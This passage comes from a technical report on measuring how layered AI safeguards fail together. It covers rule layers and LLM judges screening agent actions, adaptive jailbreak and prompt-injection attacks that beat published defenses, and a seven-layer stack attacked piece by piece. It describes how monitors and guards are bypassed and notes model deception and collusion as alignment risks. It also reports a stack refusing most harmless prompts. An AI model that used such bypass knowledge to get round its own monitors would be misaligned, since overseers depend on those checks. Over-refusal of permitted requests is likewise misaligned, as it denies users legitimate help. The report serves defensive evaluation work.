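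Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail together, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one attempt in ten is hard, and two teams each build a classifier that has a 5% chance of missing an easy attempt and a 55% chance of missing a hard one. Each classifier misses 10% of attempts overall. If the two fail independently on any given attempt, both miss an easy one 0.25% of the time and a hard one about 30% of the time. Averaged over all attempts, the joint miss rate is 3.25%, more than three times the 1% you get by multiplying 10% by 10%.

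In this model, the joint miss rate equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty. It equals the product of the safeguards' individual miss rates only if every attempt is equally hard.

Designers can reduce joint failures by building layers with different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the second classifier in the example is weak on a different tenth of the attempts, the joint miss rate falls to 0.75%, which is better than the 1% that independence would give. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies these models to AI systems that write and check software, divides the observed rate of joint failures by the rate that independence predicts. The ratio is 0.75 in the example and about 10 in Knight and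 Leveson's experiment.

### From accidents to attacks

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that these models, which treat failures as accidents, still apply when attackers choose their attempts deliberately. The defender doesn't know what an attacker will do next, even if the attacker knows exactly, so probability is still the right way for the defender to describe the next attack.

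Littlewood and Strigini consider two intrusion detectors watching the same computer network. The chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if attacks that tend to get past one detector also tend to get past the other. In some software experiments, the covariance was far larger than the product, so a buyer who picks the two best detectors won't necessarily get the best pair.

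Nobody can know a detector's chance of missing each possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. Suppose layer A misses 2% of text attacks and 18% of image attacks, while layer B misses 18% and 2%. If attackers use text and images equally often, each layer misses 10% overall. If the layers fail independently within each type, both miss the same attack 0.36% of the time. Even if their misses overlap as much as possible within each type, that rate rises only to 2%, because one layer catches 98% of text attacks and the other catches 98% of image attacks. The overall averages alone would guarantee only a joint miss rate of at most 10%. Attackers gain nothing here by switching between text and images, though they might find a third type that the developer never tested.

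How much a second layer helps also depends on the threat. The internet's domain name system relies on 13 root servers, and Littlewood and Strigini note that spreading them around the world protects well against fires and floods. But someone who found a back door in software that all the servers ran could attack 13 almost as easily as one. Keeping systems apart can at best make their failures independent. To do better, a designer has to make each layer strongest against the threats that most often get past the others.

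### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses in a five-layer stack that screens AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, before they take effect. One layer is a set of 174 rules that check the text of the proposed action for patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review.

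Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, of which the layers should have blocked 560. The study, published in October 2026, counts misses on those 560.

| Pair of layers | Misses by each layer | Joint misses expected by chance | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |

The two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did (φ = 0.43). The rules alone missed 13.4%, yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, which is about what we would expect if their misses were independent.

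The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted a referral to human review as a miss, φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the four pairs that combined rules with a judge. Using a judge from another company hardly reduced the overlap. Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and it overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models overlapped with one another.

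Yang could not determine why the judges tend to miss the same commands. Difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang scored difficulty and counted misses. Disguise does not seem to explain the rest, because two judges missed disguised commands together less often than other commands.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also wanted to express a stack's independence as a number of layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attempts, they jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate P that the tester observed, and solving for n, gives

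n = ln P ÷ ln g

Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers. Two independent layers therefore always score exactly 2. Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 59/560, or 0.105, and P is 29/560, or 0.052. Their natural logarithms are −2.25 and −2.96, so n is 2.96 ÷ 2.25, or 1.32. On this scale, the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer of the same quality would add.

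The lowest possible score depends on how far apart the two layers' miss rates are. When the layers overlap completely, their joint miss rate equals the miss rate of the better layer, so the floor is ln(smaller miss rate) ÷ ln g. The floor is 1 for Haiku and Opus because their miss rates are equal, and it rises as the miss rates move apart. One blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions. Paired with a judge that misses 10%, it would score 1.87 even if it caught nothing the judge missed. Yang's pairs with this blocklist scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which looks like near-independence but is almost no evidence of it.

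With human review counted as a miss, any two judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and all four were worth 1.65. The rules and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, though with floors below 1.1. The rules and one judge also missed fewer of the 560 actions, between 7 and 14, than all four judges together, which missed 19.

Adding rules is not always enough, because the score measures independence and an independent layer can still be weak. On a separate set of actions involving cloud services and infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of the other layer, it will let through about half of what the other layer misses.

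### An improvement that added no protection

Yang then compared adding the rules to a stack of three judges with adding a fourth judge. The two had similar miss rates on their own: the rules missed 13.9% of actions, and a fourth judge missed 13.3% on average. Yang counted the actions each addition caught that the three judges had missed, and summed the counts across the four ways to choose three judges out of four. The total was 86 for the rules and 22 for the fourth judge.

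An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's solo miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer still added only the same 86 catches as before. Nearly all the actions it caught because of the pack came from the cloud set, and all four judges had already caught those. The few changes elsewhere made no difference to any three-judge stack either. By contrast, the blocklist added 9 catches, even though it missed 85.7% of actions on its own.

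The rule pack also made the rules look less independent. On the cloud set, the score for the rules with each judge fell, for example from 2.05 to 1.88 with Opus, although the number of joint misses hadn't changed. The rules now missed fewer actions, so fewer joint misses would be expected by chance, and the same count looked like more overlap. A developer who chose layers by φ or n alone could reject a harmless improvement. Yang's result comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other packs may well add protection, but it is enough to show that a layer can score better on its own without adding protection.

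### Whether human review counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 actions for human review. The other judges sent between 2 and 17, and the rules sent 3. Yang calculated every result twice, counting these referrals first as catches and then as misses, and five conclusions changed.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
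| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 catches and the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better every time. Its accuracy rose from ordinary to easily the highest of the judges, and its overlap with the others seemed to shrink. Yang attributes this to the counting rule and warns against reading it as a comparison of vendors.

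The right count depends on what happens after the referral. A referral may be as good as a block if a competent person checks the action before it runs, but it gives no protection if nobody is there to check. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which count is right. Reviewers can also add less than expected if they see the AI's verdict before forming their own view, because their judgment is then no longer independent of it, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out.

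### Why independence remains unproved

The correlations between the rules and the judges were close to zero and not statistically significant. The rules and judges might be independent, or 560 actions might be too few to reveal a moderate correlation. To distinguish between these possibilities, Yang ran an equivalence test, which accepts independence only if the data rule out any association larger than a stated limit.

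Yang set the limit using the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one layer misses an action when the other has missed it by the odds when the other has caught it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. All four pairs failed. Three had intervals so wide that they would have failed even with a ratio of exactly 1. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5, for example, ran from 0.31 to 10. The fourth pair, the rules and Sonnet, failed because its interval of 0.36 to 1.35 extended below 0.5. It passed when Yang counted human review as a miss, but not after a correction for testing four pairs.

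Yang had also planned a looser test, which required φ to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but Yang rejected the test because a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a fairly large one remains possible for some pairs.

There is good evidence that the rules overlap with judges less than judges overlap with each other. When Yang collected new verdicts with fixed model versions, some solo miss rates changed a great deal, but the pattern of overlap hardly changed. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. With review counted as a miss, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37, and pairs of a judge and the rules scored 1.88 to 2.18.

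However, the rules come closer to independence on some test cases than on others. Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from another team's benchmark, and every layer missed most of the scripts. On this test, the rule pairs were less than halfway from complete overlap to independence, and much of the overlap seemed to come from some scripts being hard for every layer to catch.

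None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers, so the correlation between the layers' failures under attack has to be measured separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this by scoring every layer on the attacks developed against each of the others.

### Mapping shared failures without measuring them

Testers can't yet measure failures that would appear only in AI systems more capable than today's. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to identify such failures by reasoning about them. They studied alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself safe, but not monitoring or other safeguards around it.

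The seven techniques work as follows:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalization has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
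- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

Dung and Mai asked whether each technique would be vulnerable to seven conditions: (1) developers are unwilling to pay its cost; (2) AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; (3) a model learns early in training to fake good behavior; (4) AI systems collude; (5) narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment); (6) checking work is no easier than doing it; and (7) good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

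| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-check work | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
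| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) share five vulnerabilities. Debate and representation engineering share only one, poor carry-over, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two.

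A map like this is useful for deciding what to test first. It can show a single condition that would threaten every technique in a plan, possibly before anyone can build the system that would fail. It can also be a reason not to add another technique with the same weaknesses.

But the map can't provide a joint miss rate. A "yes" could mean a 1% or a 90% chance of failure. Two techniques marked "yes" for the same condition might also fail on different cases. If each fails 20% of the time under that condition, they could fail together 20% of the time, 4% of the time or never. The map also omits how likely each condition is, so counting the entries in a row is a poor way to rank techniques.

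Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai describe deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification in the text, but their table marks the technique as free of both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect to revise it. Yang's results are a good reason to follow such reasoning with measurement wherever possible. The weaknesses of judges from different companies overlapped heavily, even though it would have been natural to assume they differed.

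### How to run the measurement

The tester first chooses a fixed set of harmful attempts, groups them by type, and decides what counts as a miss. If a layer can refer cases to a person, the tester should calculate the results twice, once counting referrals as misses and once not, as Yang did, unless the human review is part of the test.

The tester then has to test every layer on every attempt, including attempts that an earlier layer would have blocked. Ordinary production logs don't contain all these results, because an attempt blocked by one layer never reaches the later ones. An output classifier also needs a response to classify, so the tester may have to let an unguarded model respond in a closed test environment. The tester records the results in a table with one row per attempt and one column per layer.

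Recording which model version produced each verdict is worthwhile. Yang requested Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the provider used Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the log. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set and 32% of those in another set. Without the log, Yang could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between types of action.

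The tester uses the table to count the joint misses for each pair of layers and for the whole stack, then compares each count with the number expected by chance. φ and the number of equivalent layers help summarize the comparison, but the counts should appear beside them.

Each joint miss rate also needs a confidence interval. For Haiku and Opus, 29 joint misses in 560 give a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 7%, which excludes the 1.1% expected under independence. For the rules and Opus, 7 joint misses give an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. This includes the 1.4% expected under independence, but also a rate nearly twice as high.

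A test that finds no joint misses doesn't rule them out. As a rule of thumb, if none of N attempts gets past both layers, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 3/N. In one of Yang's sets, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and any judge, so the joint miss rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Testing whether layers fail together takes more attempts as the layers improve. Two independent layers that each miss 0.1% of attempts would jointly miss one in a million, and confirming a rate that low would take about three million attempts without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A developer who can't confirm independence can still report the upper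 limit on the joint miss rate that the tests support.

False alarms need a separate count because overlap has the opposite effect on them. A legitimate request fails if any layer blocks it, so users are better off when the layers wrongly block the same requests. In Yang's tests on 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms. Six of the actions were flagged by both, so together they would have stopped 28 harmless actions, compared with 34 if there had been no overlap.

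Finally, someone should read the cases that every layer missed, because another layer could help only with those. With all five of Yang's main layers in place, two of the 560 harmful actions still got through, so a sixth layer could catch at most two more on that set, no matter how well it performed alone.

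## Testing the whole system against attackers who adapt

The correlations in Yang's study came from a fixed list of actions. Such a list tests how layers handle attempts that someone has already thought of, which are all that many attackers try. A more determined attacker notices what the system refuses and tries something different. To find out how well a stack holds up against that attacker, a tester has to keep changing the attack when it fails.

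### Why a fixed test set flatters a safeguard

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defense and used plenty of computing power. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defenses.

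| Defense | Approach | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the results | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

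A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Fixed attacks make defenses like these look stronger than they are, partly because developers often build a defense from known attacks and then test it on similar ones. A model can learn to refuse those examples without getting any better at resisting new attacks.

People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 competed online to break some of the defenses. In a set of scenarios that both people and an automated attack tried, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

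These results show that a well-equipped attacker can break the defenses, but they don't show how much the defenses protect against everyone else. Some of the automated attacks received the classifier's confidence score, which users of a real product don't normally see. Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses mainly one at a time. They write that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks, but they give no success rate for attacks on the combinations. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

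Later studies find the same gap, though it is often smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defenses that did best on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed-benchmark rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 that the researchers drew from the vulnerable ones.

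*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by running the same attack, with the same budget, on AI agents with and without a guard, and letting the attack adapt to the guard. The guard lowered the attack success rate from 53.3% to 43.3% in one risk category and from 43.3% to 8.3% in another. A safeguard can therefore keep much of its value against an attacker who adapts, and a tester can measure how much.

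A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may also have nothing to do with the safeguard. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, so adding a defense that did nothing would have produced the same low rate.

Recent models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The most successful adaptive attack worked on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

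Fixed tests are still useful for judging how a system handles attackers who copy published methods. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues) tested known jailbreaks against whole pipelines, including their input and output filters, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. But *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time against classifiers that had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks to 0%.

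### Three questions about one stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed attacked a seven-layer stack both piece by piece and as a whole. The layers were:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
- a statistical check for odd-looking text
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses
- a linear probe that reads activations early in the network
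- a second probe that reads them in the middle of the network
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that gives the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of its answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these layers around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training, and then around Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. They tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors and ran the main attacks three times. They designed each attack to account for the safeguard it faced.

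Some layers blocked far less once the attacker adapted. In front of Vicuna, the middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts the adaptive attack produced. The improbable-text filter blocked every prompt in one fixed attack but none of the adapted ones.

The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Can an attacker obtain the same harmful behaviors past each layer, using a new prompt for each one?
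2. Do two layers fail on the same prompt?
3. How often does an attack on the assembled stack succeed?

Suppose an attacker can get instructions for making a poison past layer A with one prompt and past layer B with another. Each layer is vulnerable on its own, but if A stops the prompt that beats B, and B stops the prompt that beats A, neither prompt gets past both. The attacker needs a single prompt that beats both layers, and testers can learn whether an attacker could find one only by attacking the layers together.

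### Obtaining the same behaviors past each layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer on its own and calculated φ, the correlation between two layers' failures, for every pair. They looked separately at pairs with the guard model, which blocked nearly everything and so had too few failures to compare. For the other 15 pairs, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like the layers share many weaknesses.

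As a control, they ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the runs. The average φ was 0.62, so the results of two attacks on the bare model matched about as closely as the results of attacks on two different safeguards. Only 5 of the 15 pairs had a higher φ than the control, by at most 0.026, and the control varied from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which two runs they compared. They reached the same conclusion with a different kind of automated attack.

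The control is so high mainly because some behaviors are easier to get out of the model than others, the same effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the association comes from difficulty. The average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 when they adjusted for how often each behavior could be obtained from the unprotected model. By this measure, difficulty explains 71% of the association. They got 83% using a statistical model of difficulty. But the first method gave only 34% on Llama 2, so neither figure holds generally.

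The layers still aren't independent, since a φ of about 0.6 is far from zero, and an easy behavior that gets past two layers does just as much harm as one that exploits a flaw in both. But a developer can't use these figures to identify which safeguards combine poorly. Without the control, a developer might have replaced a layer because of an overlap that came from the list of behaviors.

### Failing on the same prompt

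The attacks on Vicuna produced 800 final prompts, 100 for each of the seven layers and 100 for the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every layer on all 800. The improbable-text filter and the early probe failed on exactly the same prompts (φ = 1) because neither blocked anything, so every prompt reached the model. The guard model blocked 786.

The researchers had also scored the unprotected model on the same 800 prompts, which made the inactive layers easy to spot. Four of the seven layers gave nearly the same results as no safeguard.

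A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts collected there, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The check for odd-looking text blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked, so the correlation was 0.52.

### Attacking the assembled stack

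A developer who has tested each layer separately can predict how many behaviors will get past the full stack by counting those that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of a direct attack on the assembled system.

| System | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the whole system | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
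| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard model in place, the differences are too small to interpret. Without it, the six layers on Vicuna let through 57% of attacks, 10 points more than expected from the separate tests. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced this by about 7 points instead of the expected 17. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and none of the pairs let through less than its stronger layer did alone.

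They attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance in the attack may account for much of it. The attack on unprotected Vicuna succeeded on 74% of behaviors, and φ between runs was 0.62. By the joint-miss formula, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of behaviors. A tester who mistook those runs for tests of two different layers would predict a residual of 67%, which is 7 points below the actual 74%, even though the system has no safeguards. The measured residuals of the four pairs exceeded their predictions by a similar amount, 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines separate attack results in this way is likely to underestimate the residual.

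### Different attacks, different best layers

On this evidence, the guard model was the only layer that gave much protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the other automated attack, which worked differently and tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behavior, compared with 720 for the main attack.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the 720-candidate attack | Success of the 24-candidate attack |
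|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other four layers | 72% to 75% | 21% to 24% |

The low-budget attack succeeded much less often than the high-budget attack against the unprotected model, but it got past the guard model about six times as often. The researchers argue that the guard model was still of some use because 81% of the low-budget attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The guard model therefore reduced the success rate by 71 percentage points for the high-budget attack and only about 3 points for the low-budget one, a difference within the margin of error.

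The system prompt, by contrast, added nothing against the high-budget attack and 15 points against the low-budget one. A developer who tested only with the high-budget attack would keep the guard model and drop the system prompt, while one who tested only with the low-budget attack might do the reverse.

### The cost in refused requests

The full stack was close to unusable. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless prompts that a benchmark pairs with its harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 different prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals.

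Interaction between layers is a convincing explanation here. No attack was involved, and the result was the same in all three runs. The system prompt changes the context in which the model answers, and the aggregator changes the prompt itself, so the model and the probes get different inputs in the assembled stack than they did in the separate tests.

These prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so 83% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. But the result shows that a layer tuned on one kind of traffic may not work the same way on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of each adjustable layer to block 1% of a general set of instructions, and at that setting the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the paired benchmark.

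### What the study can't measure

Vicuna and Llama 2 are small, old models, and the attacks used single prompts rather than conversations or AI agents, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a current product. The need for a control is probably more general, because any list of harmful requests will contain some that are easier than others.

A more awkward limit is that the method works worst on the best safeguards. The main attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors against unprotected Llama 2. With so few successes, the three control values of φ (0.50, 0.24 and 0.17) were too scattered to be a useful benchmark for the pairs. The full stack blocked all 300 attempts and refused all 100 harmless prompts, so there was nothing to compare.

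Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest checking for this problem before running the full experiment. The developer runs the attack on the unprotected model and then gives it the harmless prompts. If the attack almost never works, or the model refuses almost everything, correlations between the layers won't be informative. The developer can still report how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeded.

### Whether correlation matters against an intelligent attacker

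One objection to measuring the correlation between layers' failures at all is that an intelligent attacker will look for a prompt that beats every layer, however rarely the layers failed together in testing.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a deliberate attack is uncertain from the defender's point of view. But they say deliberate attacks differ from accidents because someone who finds a hole may exploit it intensively until the system's owner closes it. The rate of successful attacks before the discovery is then a poor guide to the rate afterwards. One measure they suggest is the average time to the first successful intrusion.

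That is a good argument for using probability, but it doesn't justify relying on a correlation measured on last year's attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that an attacker can see what the layers have in common and choose prompts accordingly, so the correlation changes with the attacker. They recommend treating a result from a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the layers' failures are. Yang likewise warns that the near-independence of the rules and AI judges doesn't protect against an attack aimed at the cases both would miss.

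The objection applies to good results but not to bad ones. Yang found that 29 of 560 actions got past both AI judges in one pair. An attacker already has those 29 ways through, and adapting can only add to them. But if two layers had no misses in common, it might just be that nobody had looked hard enough. Fixed cases can therefore expose a weak combination, but a developer needs to attack a combination before relying on it.

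### A protocol for testing the whole stack

The test should use the system that customers will use, with the same model version, thresholds and order of layers. In *NRT-Bench*, guardrails helped one model and made another easier to attack, which is a good reason not to substitute a cheaper model. Each layer should also receive only the information it would have in deployment. Test software often gives layers more than that. Zhang and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated their own results, and they found the same flaw in four other published test programs and in the benchmark itself.

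Each new version, even a point release, needs its own test because it may be less robust than the one before. Franco ran two families of attack on all three Anthropic models. Together, the attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may come from the newer attacking model that Franco used for Fable 5.1.

The tester should use several families of attack that work in different ways, and include human attackers if possible. The tester should also keep a fixed set of attacks, because it takes few resources to run and because in *AutoDojo* the fixed attack sometimes did better than the adaptive one against weak defenses. The tester should report the results for each family separately, because a real attacker can choose the one that works best. An average would hide the guard model's weakness in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study.

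At least some of the attacks should target the stack itself. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defenses against five attacks. Their strongest combination used input guards, a step that modifies the prompt, and output guards. It reduced attack success by an average of 97.4% on two older models, by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini. These results are encouraging for layering, but Luo and Han chose the five attacks from a set of 19 for their success against undefended models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense.

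Any reported attack success rate should come with how many tries the attacker had, what feedback came back and what the attacker knew about the defenses. The number of tries matters even without a jailbreak. In the same study, plain harmful requests worked on Vicuna for 58% of the goals within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. A paper could report any of these as its attack success rate. The attacker should also have the same tries, feedback and knowledge with and without the safeguards, or the comparison will reflect differences in the attack as well as the protection the safeguards add.

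In the control without safeguards, the tester attacks the unprotected model directly, then also gives it the prompts that the attack on the stack produced, because an attack on a safeguard may happen to find better prompts. On Llama 2, for example, the main attack succeeded on 15% of behaviors with no safeguard and 50% with the aggregator. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the prompts from the aggregator attack to the unprotected model, 42% of them worked, compared with 53% behind the aggregator in the same run. Most of the aggregator's apparent harm therefore came from the better prompts, and chance could explain the rest.

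It also helps to record which component refused each request. Zhang and colleagues tested two guards by sending 100 harmful requests as images to a model behind each one. The first guard blocked 99 requests and the second blocked none, but the whole system refused 100 and 91 respectively, because the model itself refused 91 of the requests that the second guard let through. Testers can count these refusals separately without running more attacks, because a guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message that appears in the logs.

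The tester should repeat the whole experiment, preferably more than twice. After two runs on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a control φ of 0.50 and no pair of layers above it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run lowered the average control to 0.30 and put eight pairs above it. Even with Vicuna set to always pick its most likely next word, 6.3% of its responses changed when the researchers gave it the same prompts again.

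Grading also introduces errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of repeated comparisons. It also refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader classified 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting all the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 points for most layers. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Depending on the model and the attack, the judges confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that an earlier grader had flagged. A person should read a sample of the responses, including some that the graders disagree on or refuse to grade.

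Finally, the tester should send legitimate requests through the same system at the same settings, including both ordinary traffic and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The tester should also measure refusals directly, because a general score for answer quality can miss them. Luo and Han tried 250 borderline but harmless prompts on GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected none of them without added defenses. Their strongest combination of defenses rejected 7.6%, yet its score for answer quality was 1.4% higher than the unprotected model's. A pair of small input guards rejected only 1.2% and cut attack success by 90.4%, but lowered the quality score by 6.3%.

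## Interpreting a bypass, or a test that finds none

Luo and Han's strongest combination of defenses stopped every attack they tried on GPT-5.4-mini. Developers who get a result like that will want to know how high the real attack success rate could still be. If a safeguard fails a test, they need to work out how much the failure matters.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attack has the same probability p of succeeding, and one attempt's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make an unbroken run of failures very unlikely, so we can look for the p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

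(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n independent attempts all fail, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true success rate. This rule of thumb, called the rule of three, also bounded the joint miss rate in Yang's data. Thirty failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as about 10%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

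The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The rule also requires the attempts to be independent and a fair sample of the attacks the developer is worried about, and safeguard tests often don't meet these conditions.

### Seven hundred and twenty failed attacks on Auto Mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve many of these actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks them instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on most plans in August 2026.

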